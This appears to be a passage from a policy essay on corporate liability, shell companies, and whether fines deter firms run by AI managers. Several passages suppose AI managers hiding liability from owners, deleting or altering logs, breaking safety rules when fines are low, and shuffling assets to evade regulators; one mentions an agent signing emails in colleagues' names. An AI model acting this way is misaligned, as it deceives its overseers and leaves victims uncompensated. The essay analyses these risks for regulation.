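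Schwarcz adds an explanation based on cost. A company that sells its trucks to an unrelated buyer and leases them back is no poorer, because it now has cash instead of trucks. It becomes judgment-proof only if it then pays the cash out to its shareholders. By then it may have paid tax on the sale. The buyer is also renting trucks to a company that might not be able to pay, and victims may sue the buyer because it is the only party with money. The buyer would want compensation for these risks, and that compensation could easily exceed what the seller gains by avoiding liability.

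Related companies face fewer of these obstacles. One owner controls them all, so they do not need to bargain over who gains. Schwarcz concedes that theory alone cannot predict how common such arrangements will become, and relies on White's data and on the legal penalties for abusing the arrangements.

LoPucki was wrong at least about the pace, since large companies still buy liability insurance and pay damages thirty years later. But White's data are less relevant to AI-run firms than to the companies LoPucki had in mind. They come from the accounts of public companies, which combine each parent with its subsidiaries and so would not show assets moving between subsidiaries. White set private companies aside because few of them could cause enough harm to matter much to society, but a small carrier that could burn down a neighbourhood is one of the exceptions. Schwarcz's arguments about unrelated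 buyers also do not apply to an owner who sets up ten carriers from the start.

### Which costs fall when software runs the companies

An AI manager would probably make it much cheaper to keep records for many companies. Each company needs its own accounts, contracts and tax returns, which could cost a small business more than $7,800 per extra company if people did the work. The AI could do most of it for little more than the cost of computing. LoPucki also noted in 2018 that software controlling one company could use that company's legal powers to form others.

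Better records would also make the separation between the companies harder to challenge in court. Owners of small businesses often pay personal bills from the company account or forget which company signed a contract, and courts hold this against them. A reliable AI manager would make fewer such mistakes, but current agents might make many. An agent like Mona, which signed emails with its colleagues' names, could easily mix up ten companies.

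Schwarcz's list of deterrents includes bad publicity and personal and criminal liability. These would be weaker if no human manager had to take part, but most AI-run firms would still have an owner whom newspapers could criticize and prosecutors could charge. Deterrence is harder when the owner asks only for lower costs and never learns that the AI manager divided the business to achieve them, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that the owner intended anything unlawful.

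Other costs would not fall. Transferring trucks from one company to another can still trigger tax if they have risen in value, although a business that begins as ten companies has no gains to tax. Regulators may require ten licences, and insurers may charge more for ten small policies than for one large one. Lenders and leasing firms would still worry about being paid, but they can get a guarantee from the owner, which doesn't protect accident victims.

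White and Schwarcz have the better argument about large, established companies, because their reputations and existing assets make them expensive to divide into shell companies. Their argument is much weaker for new, small AI-run firms, for which the main cost of dividing was the paperwork.

### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

American factories provide evidence on whether protecting owners more strongly from liability makes companies less careful. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make whoever is responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up. Cleanups cost $43 million on average and can bankrupt the subsidiary that ran the site. Some appeals courts then made the parent company pay if it had been able to control the subsidiary.

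The Supreme Court rejected that test in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent has to pay only if a court has grounds to pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself managed the operations that caused the pollution.

The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in regions where courts had used the broader test, and changed little where courts already used a narrow one. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals, in effect comparing plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

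In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution, such as waste dumped in landfills, by 5–9% relative to the other plants. They also cut back by 15–17% on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care.

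The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as expected, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have valued this protection, since shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1% around the time of the oral arguments, after adjusting for market movements.

This is good evidence that partitioning reduces care, but the reduction was moderate. The precaution disappears in the ten-carrier example because managers there are assumed to follow the calculation exactly. The people running these plants evidently had other reasons to limit pollution. An AI manager might follow the calculation more closely than they did, though the study doesn't show whether it would.

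*Bestfoods* could also make some AI-run groups easier to sue. If a parent company operates the agent that runs every subsidiary's plant, a claimant could argue that the parent itself managed the pollution. The outcome might depend on which company paid for the agent, set its instructions and could stop it.

### Fines that regulators could not collect

Penalties can be hard to collect from a business that has few physical assets and can easily start again, as illegal telemarketing shows. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission had fined robocallers $208.4 million since 2015 and collected $6,790. The Federal Trade Commission had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it since 2004, or about 8%.

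Shell companies explain only part of the difference between the fines and the payments. The Federal Communications Commission must ask the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines. Some callers had spent the money, and others were abroad. The figures are also weak evidence about businesses such as the carrier, which needs trucks and depots that a court can find.

Penalties on individuals do not always stop the calls either. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission fined a network of companies almost $300 million for making more than five billion calls about car warranties in three months. Two men behind the network, Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones, were already banned from telemarketing for life.

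A phoenix company takes over the business of a company that closed without paying its debts. The accounting firm PwC estimated that illegal phoenix activity cost Australia between A$2.9 billion and A$5.1 billion in the year to June 2016. The British government said in 2018 that the data protection regulator had recovered only 54% of the £17.8 million in fines it had imposed for nuisance calls since 2010. Some directors had put their companies into insolvency and reopened under another name.

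Britain and Australia both responded by focusing on the people who run companies. Since December 2018, the British regulator has been able to personally fine directors up to £500,000. In 2021, Australia introduced a permanent identification number for every director so that officials can track a person from one company to the next.

An AI-run firm might have no human director to fine or to give an identification number, as Australia does. Markovic reports a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre in which copied companies pass assets to each other whenever a regulator pursues one. This is phoenix activity with no human directors involved. An equivalent of Australia's number would have to identify the owner, or the AI manager, as Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps.

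### What a claimant has to prove

Courts already have several ways to look past the boundaries between companies, but the claimant has to justify each of them.

| Remedy | What the claimant usually has to prove | When it is least useful |
|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | The owner ignored the separation between owner and company, and respecting it now would lead to fraud or injustice | The companies kept separate accounts and proper records |
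| Fraudulent transfer law | The company moved assets to avoid creditors, or received too little for them when it was insolvent or short of capital | The company never held the assets, or the time limit has passed |
| Successor liability | The new company took on the old one's debts, merged with it in substance, merely continues it, or exists to escape its debts | The owners have changed, or nobody can connect the two companies |

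Veil piercing makes owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability. The standard varies by state. Delaware's courts consider factors such as whether the company had enough capital and observed corporate formalities. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a much stricter rule in Texas, where a claimant must show that the individual committed actual fraud, primarily for that individual's direct benefit. The Texas rule covers contracts and disputes arising from them, so a pedestrian hit by the company's truck would not have to meet it.

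Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) is the classic study of how often courts pierce the veil. The law firm FBT Gibbons reports that courts did so in about 40% of Thompson's 1,600 decisions, which went up to 1985, and in about 36% of a sample from 1985 to 1995. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, combined the later studies and found no significant downward trend. Thompson also found that courts pierced the veil less often in tort cases (31%) than in contract cases (42%). Hansmann and Kraakman's argument would recommend the reverse, since contract creditors could have protected themselves.

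Even a 40% chance of piercing would not make the ten carriers careful if the owner had nothing beyond the companies. After an accident, a carrier would certainly lose its own $500,000, and there would be a 40% chance that the other nine lost their combined $4.5 million. The expected loss is $2.3 million, which is less than the $3 million needed to make the precaution worth buying. To reach that level, the chance of piercing would have to exceed 56%. If the owner could pay the whole $10 million, a 27% chance would be enough, so veil piercing deters rich owners much better than poor ones.

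The true chance of veil piercing is also uncertain. *Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) points out that as few as 3% of federal trial court decisions come with a written opinion that researchers can easily find, and that judges do not choose those cases at random. Boyd and Hoffman instead followed lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2005 from the complaint onward. Companies with few employees were more likely to lose motions about veil piercing. Owners of AI-run firms, which may have no employees, might therefore face a higher risk, but the pattern could also reflect sloppy records at small human-run companies.

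Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors recover assets that a company has moved out of their reach. Creditors can prove that the company meant to avoid paying them, usually from circumstances such as a secret transfer to a relative or a related company just before a lawsuit. Or they can show that the company got too little in return and was left insolvent or with too little capital. This second route suits AI-run firms because a court need not decide what the AI manager intended. Most American states set a time limit of about four years for these claims. The law does not help against a company that had almost nothing from the beginning, because there is no transfer to undo.

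Successor liability is meant for phoenix companies, which carry on an indebted company's business but leave its debts behind. A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its debts, but a court can make the buyer pay them if it is essentially the same business as the seller. Courts look closely at whether the two have the same owners and managers. An AI manager raises a new problem, since two companies might run the same model because one continues the other or because both bought a popular product. Shared memory, instructions and customer lists would be better evidence of continuity than the name of the model.

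Claims against property could avoid some of these difficulties. The maritime rule that Leibo and colleagues want to adapt lets a court seize the ship itself. If road accident victims had a similar claim on the truck that hit them, it would not matter which company owned the truck. But a truck is worth far less than $10 million, so the claim would cover only a small part of the losses from the worst accidents.

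### Businesses without a company

Owners who never register a company can lose the protection of limited liability. This has happened to participants in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run a business that operates largely through software.

Ooki DAO took over a platform where users traded cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The platform's founders had run it through a company, bZeroX, until they transferred control to token holders in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, said they had hoped to put the platform beyond the reach of the law. In 2022 the company and the founders agreed to pay $250,000, and the regulator sued the DAO as an unincorporated association made up of the token holders who had voted. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 a federal judge ordered it to pay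 $643,542 and shut down its website.

Private claimants have made similar arguments. After a hacker stole about $55 million from the same platform, some of its users sued for negligence. A court ruled in 2023 that they had plausibly alleged a general partnership, in which every partner is personally liable for the business's debts. In 2024 another court let a claim over token sales proceed against Lido DAO, which runs a large cryptocurrency service, and three of its investors (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly). The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth investor because the complaint said too little about its role in running the DAO.

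The two rulings in private lawsuits came at an early stage, when courts assume the claimant's allegations are true, so they do not establish that the investors owe anything. But they expose wealthy participants to a risk that shareholders do not face. Running a business through software therefore does not in itself protect the people behind it.

Participants can usually avoid this risk by registering their DAO. Wyoming has let DAOs form LLCs since 2021, and the Marshall Islands also registers them. Lawmakers can attach conditions to the protection, such as requiring insurance or limiting corporate groups. Delaware's draft bill, for example, would bar one AIC from owning another.

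### Finding out who owns what

Victims can use these remedies only if they can find out who owns the companies. A register of owners helps them show that ten carriers belong to one person, or that a new company has the same owner as one that closed. They still have to prove the rest of their case, because the register does not make the owner liable.

The United States had planned to collect this information from about 32 million companies under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. Since then, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state have had to report, and they need not name American owners. The ten carriers would not have to report if their owner had formed them in Delaware. Even the original plan would have given victims little direct help, because the database would have been open only to officials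 and banks.

European registers also became less open after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that unrestricted public access violated owners' privacy. EU rules adopted in 2024 grant access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. Britain still lets anyone search its register for free, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identities.

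None of these registers was designed to record which AI agent manages a company. That information would matter most when one agent runs several companies with different registered owners, because the owners' names would not connect them. The A-corp registry would record both the owner and the AI manager's key, but it could connect the companies only if it also recorded which keys belonged to the same agent.

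## What the record shows about fines on companies

A regulator may fail to deter a company even when it knows who owns the company and can seize its assets. Most research on this problem concerns solvent companies run by humans, but it provides a baseline for AI-run firms. If penalties often fail to deter companies that can easily pay them, ensuring that an AI-run firm has enough assets to pay will not guarantee that penalties deter it.

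### The deterrence trap

If a violation earns a company *G* and the authorities catch offenders with probability *q*, the fine must exceed *G* ÷ *q* to make the violation unprofitable on average. When *q* is small, that fine can be more than the company owns. The law professor John Coffee named this problem the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn* (1981).

Coffee's example is a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of getting caught. The necessary fine is

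$1 million ÷ 0.08 = $12.5 million.

If a company can pay at most $10 million and has an 8% chance of being fined, its expected loss is at most $800,000, so a crime that earns $1 million still leaves it at least $200,000 ahead on average. More generally, no fine can deter a company with wealth *W* from a violation that earns more than *q* × *W*, where *q* is the chance of being fined.

| Chance of detection | Largest gain a fine can offset, company worth $100,000 | Company worth $10 million | Company worth $10 billion |
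|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $5 million | $5 billion |
| 8% | $8,000 | $800,000 | $800 million |
| 1% | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |

A company can be in the trap without being judgment-proof. Suppose the hazardous-goods carrier had $10 million. It could pay for a $10 million accident, and a fire in a neighbourhood would be hard to hide. But if it could save $1 million by secretly dumping leaking containers in a river, with an 8% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to make the dumping unprofitable. The carrier couldn't pay that, even if the dumping caused only $3 million in damage.

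Coffee thought that many corporate crimes stay hidden because the victims don't know that anyone has harmed them. Someone made ill by a toxic product, for example, may never connect the two. Price-fixing is easier to discover than a safety violation inside one company, because it involves several companies and more employees who might talk.

Very large fines also hurt shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, which makes judges reluctant to impose them. Fining an AI-run firm with one owner and no staff would hurt fewer innocent people, so a court might be more willing to bankrupt it. Coffee also examined an "equity fine", paid in the company's own shares. This would give the state a claim on future profits as well as on the cash the company could raise today.

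### What the systematic reviews found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest attempt to pool the evidence on whether legal measures reduce corporate crime. The researchers wrote it for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assesses research on social policy. They searched 41 databases and other sources up to 2012 and found 265 eligible studies. These included experiments, surveys on how people would act in a hypothetical case, comparisons before and after a change in enforcement, and correlations in official records.

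Simpson and colleagues grouped the studies by type of measure, by whether they looked at individuals, companies or regions, and by whether they followed their subjects over time. This was sensible, but it left most of the averages based on fewer than ten results. The averages below come from studies that looked at companies and did not follow them over time. A positive figure means less offending.

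| Measure | Type of figure | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.02 | −0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group comparison | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group comparison | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
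| Several types of measure together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The group comparisons are in standard deviations, so they are not on the same scale as the correlations. Across the review, 16 of 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, two for regulatory policy and two for combined measures. No average for punitive sanctions alone was significant, whether the studies covered individuals, companies or regions.

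The interval for the ten correlations runs from slightly below zero to 0.18, which is consistent with fines having either no deterrent effect or a modest one. The correlation for combined measures is also small, at 0.11, which means that differences in those measures account for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

The results for regulatory policy conflict, with eight group comparisons showing a large effect on average and eighteen correlations showing none. The way researchers measure offending may explain part of this. Inspectors uncover hidden violations and tend to visit the worst companies, so official records can show more offending where inspections are frequent, even if inspections reduce it. Simpson and colleagues found that studies based on self-reports usually showed more deterrence than studies based on official records, though people may overstate how law-abiding they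 are.

Studies with better designs tended to find weaker deterrent effects. Experiments on sanctions found less deterrence than other studies did, and so did studies of punitive sanctions that controlled for other influences. Simpson and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent effect of prosecution may come from the damage it does to a company's reputation.

Only combined measures had a small but consistent effect on both individuals and companies. Simpson and colleagues think this fits "responsive regulation", in which a regulator chooses from a range of tools according to how a company behaves. But the evidence is thin, because all of these averages come from studies that did not follow companies or people over time, and a study of several measures together cannot show which of them worked.

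Two years later, four of the reviewers published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 results from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. The research organization 3ie, which appraises reviews, rates its confidence in the first review (Simpson and colleagues) as "high" and in the second as "low", so the second adds little weight to the first.

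Boomhower's results on Texas oil producers and Akey and Appel's on factory pollution are stronger evidence that companies respond to liability. But those studies measured the effects of rules about who pays and whether they can, and a company may respond differently to the occasional fine.

### Cartels that profit after paying

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or share out contracts instead of competing. Cartels are useful for studying deterrence because economists can estimate the companies' gain, which is roughly the amount they overcharge customers. In *Does Crime Pay?*, Connor and Lande (2019) compared overcharges with penalties for 75 cartels sanctioned in the United States. The penalties included fines, payments to victims who sued, and time in prison or under house arrest, with each year of confinement valued at $6 million.

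Connor and Lande calculate the optimal penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of detection and conviction, which they put at 25–30%. If customers would have paid $100 million in a competitive market and a cartel adds 23%, the median overcharge in their data, the harm is $23 million. At a 25% chance, the penalty should be $92 million. Actual penalties averaged between 9% and 21% of the optimal level, depending on the method. A cartel that was caught and paid 10% of the $92 million would hand over $9.2 million and keep $13.8 million.

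Penalties reached the best level for deterrence in at most two of 75 cartels studied. American law lets a cartel's victims claim three times their losses, which ought to make private lawsuits a strong deterrent, but in a sample of 71 cartels the median settlement was 37% of the victims' losses before tripling.

The detection rate is the least certain number in this calculation, since nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Even at 21% of the best level, which assumes a 25% chance of detection, the penalty is only 84% of the overcharge. A typical cartel would therefore have made money even if the authorities caught every cartel.

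The comparison leaves out some costs that Connor and Lande think are small, including the companies' own legal fees and any lost business. It also leaves out interest on the overcharges, and including it would make cartels look more profitable. More importantly, the sample contains only cartels that formed, so it cannot show how many others the penalties prevented, if any.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

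*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines one decision in much more detail, using internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. The chemical company DuPont used a substance called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon. By 1984, people in the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year they learned it had entered the water supply near a plant in West Virginia. DuPont's executives met to choose between giving up PFOA, incinerating the emissions, and carrying on as before. They chose to carry on, and DuPont doubled production.

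Shapira and Zingales estimate what each choice was worth in 1984, counting money due in later years at a discount.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | $369 million, a deliberately low estimate |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

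The incinerator cost about a twentieth of the harm, so society was clearly better off with it. But for DuPont, spending $18.8 million to avoid $100 million was worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 19%.

The penalties look small because they came so late. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar due in 33 years is worth less than five cents. If DuPont had paid the same penalties in 1984, adjusted for the 4.2% inflation that Shapira and Zingales assume, they would have come to about $370 million. The incinerator would then have been worth building at any chance of detection above about 5%.

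Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, since regulators knew little about what chemical companies were hiding. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered a limited amnesty in 1991, companies filed 11,000 reports about chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

The executives may also never have made this calculation. A memo about the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure to PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important information, and that insiders in the 1980s called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". The documents show that insiders knew of the legal risk, but they do not prove that anyone compared it with the cost of the incinerator. The figures show only that a company maximizing its value could have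 made the same choice.

A single case cannot show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was wealthy, respected and known for long-term planning, so the usual theories of deterrence would predict good behaviour. Its reputation did not restrain it, and by the time the pollution became news, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the coverage.

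Raising the penalty might not help, because a larger fine also gives a company more reason to hide the evidence. Charging interest from the date of the harm would address delay more directly. Connor and Lande recommend this for cartels, and Shapira and Zingales want to redesign the interest rules for similar reasons.

### Losses beyond the fine

Companies can lose far more than the fine when customers and investors learn what they did. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, while the companies' market value fell by 38% on average as the news came out.

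Part of that fall only corrects a price that the false accounts had inflated. For a company worth $100 million before the news, the average loss of $38 million would divide roughly as follows:

- $9.3 million corrects the inflated price.
- $3.3 million covers expected legal penalties.
- $25.3 million reflects lost reputation, meaning that investors expect lower sales and higher costs of borrowing and doing business.

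Karpoff and colleagues estimate the loss from reputation by subtracting the other two from the total, so the estimate could include the effect of other bad news, such as investors concluding that the managers were incompetent. News of an American investigation also tends to come out in stages over several years, which makes the total harder to measure.

Reputational losses are easier to isolate in British enforcement from the 2000s, because financial regulators there announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and investors rarely sued afterwards. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices reacted to announcements from 2001 to January 2011. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. They ruled out the possibility that investors were reacting to the loss of future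 profits from the forbidden activity.

A company's loss of reputation depended on who its victims were and was unrelated to the size of the fine. Share prices fell when a company had wronged its own customers or investors, but the announcement had no effect when the victims were third parties, as in money laundering. This makes sense because a bank's customers have little reason to leave if it has treated them well and harmed somebody else. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should set much higher penalties for harm to third parties.

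Pollution seems to follow the same pattern. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* summarizes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, in which the first report of an allegation cut share values by an average of 1.69%. That is far below the 38% loss for false accounts, although the 38% combines the losses from several announcements in each case.

Concern for reputation is therefore weakest as a deterrent when a company harms strangers, who most need tort law. A customer can leave a company, and a lender can charge it more, but a pedestrian or a neighbour has no business to withdraw. If the hazardous-goods carrier delivered on time and at a low price, its customers might stay after a fire that destroyed other people's homes. They would have a selfish reason to leave only if they feared for their own goods or liability.

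Reputational damage can't solve the deterrence trap either. It adds to the total penalty, but a company still can't lose more than it is worth, and it suffers the damage only if somebody discovers the violation.

### Companies that offend again

Many large companies have been involved in serious offences. Coffee cites a *Fortune* magazine survey of 1,043 major corporations, which found that 11% had been involved in at least one major offence, such as bribery, fraud or price-fixing, between 1970 and 1980.

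In October 2021, the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This suggests that earlier penalties often failed to prevent further crimes, but it doesn't measure how well penalties work. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to offend than a small manufacturer, and prosecutors may watch it more closely after the first case. Measuring the effect of penalties would require comparing punished companies with similar ones that committed similar offences and escaped punishment.

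The total that companies pay in fines is even less informative. *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* puts fines on financial companies at about $400 billion worldwide between 2008 and 2020, but a high total could mean that regulators became stricter, that companies kept offending, or both.

### Damages and medical care

Most of this evidence concerns fines and other public penalties. Medical malpractice provides a test of tort damages, because many American states have capped what patients can receive for pain and suffering. A cap lowers what a careless doctor or hospital can expect to pay, so if damages deter carelessness, patients should be less safe after a state introduces one.

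*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that caps on damages were associated with more preventable harm to hospital patients. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced by Public Citizen, five states introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, and patient safety in their hospitals generally fell compared with states that did not change their rules. Looking at changes over time makes it less likely that the result merely reflects long-standing differences between states.

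Other researchers have often found no such effect. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on these damages generally reduce the risk of malpractice claims and the use of health care without making patients worse off. On this view, doctors had been ordering unnecessary treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, funded the review, which is a reason to read its judgments carefully but not to dismiss them.

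Researchers may disagree partly because they interpret studies that find no effect differently. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that such a result can mean either that a cap did no harm or that the estimate was too imprecise to detect it. Zabinski and Black also looked specifically at preventable harm, where carelessness is most likely to show. Caps might increase this kind of harm while reducing unnecessary treatment, which has its own risks, so both findings could be right.

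Research shows that doctors respond to liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study of military bases, where active-duty patients cannot sue doctors for malpractice. The study found that this immunity led doctors to order fewer diagnostic procedures. It is less clear whether the extra procedures that liability encourages make patients safer. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, called the wider evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades of research.

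Malpractice is also an imperfect guide to AI-run firms, because most doctors have insurance that pays the damages. A lawsuit still takes up their time, causes them stress and harms their reputation. If doctors are cautious because of these personal consequences, damages would have less effect on a firm with no human manager.

### What would carry over to an AI-run firm

Human-run companies rarely face just one penalty. A prosecution may lead to a fine, bad publicity, private lawsuits, closer inspections and dismissals. If offending then falls, researchers usually cannot tell which of these caused it. Armour and colleagues use share prices to separate the effect of the fine from that of lost reputation, but share prices do not show whether the companies behaved better afterwards. All the companies in this research had human managers, so there is no comparison to show how much deterrence would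 remain without them.

The influences can still be sorted by what each one needs in order to work.

| Influence | What could carry over | What an AI-run firm would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and damages | The firm loses money, which its AI manager can include in a calculation | A manager who dreads the lawsuit itself |
| Reputation | Customers, suppliers and lenders can refuse to deal with the firm | A manager with a career to protect and, in many cases, a share price |
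| Inspections and monitoring | Inspectors can check equipment, accounts and the AI's logs | A personal relationship between inspector and manager |
| Prosecution of individuals | Prosecutors can charge an owner or another person who committed an offence | A manager who could go to prison |

Fines carry over most directly to AI-run firms, and so does the deterrence trap. An AI-run shop that starts with $100,000, as Luna's did, would be near the bottom of the range of companies that fines can influence. With an 8% chance of detection, no fine it could pay would offset the gain from a violation worth more than $8,000. If access to the AI manager's logs raised that chance to 50%, the limit would rise to $50,000, as it would if the firm had more than six times the assets.

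An AI manager that maximized the firm's present value would also discount a distant penalty, as the DuPont calculation does. Charging interest on the penalty from the date of the harm would offset this discount whether a person or a program made the decision, as long as the firm still existed and could pay.

Misconduct by an AI-run firm might damage the model's reputation more than the firm's. Karpoff and Armour studied companies with traded shares, which a small AI-run firm would usually not have. Its customers could still leave, but if one carrier's AI manager falsified safety records, customers might avoid every carrier that used the same model. The developer would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but careful firms using the model would also lose business.

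Inspections could work better on AI-run firms than on human-run ones, because an inspector could review a complete record of decisions instead of relying on interviews. But they may also lose some of their present effect, since Simpson and colleagues suggest that individual managers respond to regulators partly because they know them personally and want to avoid their disapproval. A court could also put an AI-run firm on probation, as American courts have done with human-run companies, and require it to restrict or replace its AI manager. Replacing a model would probably be easier than changing the habits of a large workforce.

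The loss of prison as a threat looks less serious in the cartel data than Hoel and Aguirre's argument about M-corps suggests. In 48 of Connor and Lande's 75 cartels, nobody went to prison. On average, the time served was worth $13.6 million per cartel, or 17% of the average fine. Multiplying the value of a year in prison by ten would not significantly change Connor and Lande's conclusion. But this estimate puts prison in dollar terms, and managers may not treat it as one more business cost. Almost all of the cartels with the very lowest penalties had escaped criminal punishment. Their penalties were low partly because victims find it harder to win damages when no criminal court has already established the facts.

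Human-run companies also employ people who can report wrongdoing. Connor and Lande want to reward people who expose cartels, and Shapira and Zingales propose a similar scheme for pollution. In an AI-run firm with no staff, nobody inside could claim the reward. Regulators would depend much more on the AI manager's logs, which would be useful only if the manager could not delete or rewrite them.

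## How a penalty reaches a human manager and an AI manager

When a court fines a company, the money comes from the shareholders, most of whom had no part in the violation. The fine deters future violations only if it matters to whoever decides whether to commit them. In a company run by people, the fine affects that person indirectly and often weakly. In an AI-run firm, it may not affect the decision-maker at all unless someone has arranged for it to.

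### From the shareholders to the manager

A company's fine can hurt its managers by lowering profits, which reduces their bonuses and the value of their shares. The board may also dismiss them, prosecutors may charge them, and colleagues and newspapers may blame them by name. Buell, a law professor at Duke, points out that penalties have to influence what managers do, and that this is harder to get right when the managers did not commit the offence themselves.

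Often the offender is an employee further down. The company is then usually subject to vicarious liability, which *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) defines as the strict liability of a principal for an agent's misconduct. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) explains why it can make sense to hold a company liable for what an employee did. The authorities may never identify the employee, who probably couldn't pay a large fine anyway. But the company can watch its staff, investigate complaints, and report or dismiss offenders, and liability gives it a reason to do so. Liability also discourages companies from doing too much harmful business.

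Strict vicarious liability can also discourage a company from monitoring its staff, because monitoring produces evidence against the company. Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, the authorities detect 15% of them, and each detected violation costs the company $2 million. The company expects to pay $3 million a year. A monitoring programme would prevent two of the ten violations, but its records would raise the chance of detection to 25%, so expected fines would rise to $4 million and the company would be better off without the programme. If the law halved the fine for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find, expected fines would fall to $2 million, and a programme that cost less than $1 million a year would pay for itself. Arlen and Kraakman favour mixed rules of this kind, in which a company remains liable but pays less if it has monitored its staff and reported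 wrongdoing.

An AI manager can police its helper agents with little effort, since it can read everything they write. But only the owner can police the manager, and the manager may control the logs the owner needs. If the manager counts fines as a cost, it has the same reason as the company in the example to stop keeping records. A legal duty to keep logs that the manager cannot alter would remove that option.

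According to ProMarket, American federal law traditionally holds companies accountable for their employees' crimes, but many states and other countries hold a company liable only for crimes by its board or senior management. Under such a rule, a firm whose only senior manager is an AI might escape a criminal fine unless the law treated the AI's decisions as the firm's own.

### One violation and two managers

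Suppose a company can gain $400,000 by breaking a safety rule. The fine is $2 million, and there is a 15% chance that the authorities find out. The expected fine is $300,000, so a company that cares only about average profit breaks the rule and comes out $100,000 ahead. It would do so until the fine passed

$400,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $2.67 million.

Now suppose a human manager makes the decision. The violation would earn the manager a $40,000 bonus but carries a 5% chance of losing $1 million in future earnings. (The company has a 15% chance of being caught, and the manager would take the blame in a third of those cases.) The expected loss is $50,000, so the manager refuses, even though the violation would have been profitable for the shareholders.

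A manager's private interests can also favor a violation that loses the company money. If the fine is $3 million and the bonus $60,000, the violation costs the company $50,000 on average, but the manager expects to gain $10,000 and goes ahead. An AI manager that pursued only the company's profit would do the opposite of the human in both cases, breaking the rule when the fine was $2 million and obeying it when the fine was $3 million. Replacing the human therefore removes a safeguard where fines are too low, but stops managers from breaking rules for their own gain where fines are high enough. If most penalties are as far below the necessary level as Connor and Lande found for cartels, the lost safeguard matters more.

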